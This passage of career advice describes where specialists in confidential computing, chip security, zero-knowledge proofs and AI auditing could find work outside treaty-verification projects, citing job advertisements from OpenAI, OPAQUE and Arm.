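Confidential computing perhaps has the widest job market. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team that uses trusted execution environments to keep users' data private even from OpenAI. *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes another OpenAI team, which works on trusted computing and cryptography. Outside the AI labs, *Principal Engineer (CC / Security)* is an advertisement from OPAQUE, a startup that sells cryptographic evidence that a company's AI systems followed its privacy rules. Someone who has built attestation tools for auditors would already know much of what these employers need.

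Hardware-security specialists can work for chip companies. In an August job advertisement, *Security IP Verification Engineer* (2026), Arm asked for experience with secure startup, key management and the protected part of a chip that other security features rely on. The job is in semiconductor design verification and is one place where the two professions overlap. Md Kawser Bepary joined the chip-security company Caspia Technologies after finishing a doctorate at the University of Florida in 2025 on finding physical side channels before a chip goes into production.

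Experts in zero-knowledge proofs can return to the blockchain industry, where several of them started. Engineers who can design circuit boards and write firmware can work for many employers, including makers of ordinary security devices. For policy researchers, the closest alternatives are export compliance and AI auditing. 80,000 Hours expects third-party auditing to grow as more AI rules take effect, and the work may include checking how companies use their computing power and protect their models.

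Other employers are least likely to value knowledge that is useful only for a treaty, such as how to limit hidden computation with repeated memory wipes. Someone who spends two years on such a problem would benefit from publishing the statistics, cryptography or electronics behind it in a form that those employers can judge.
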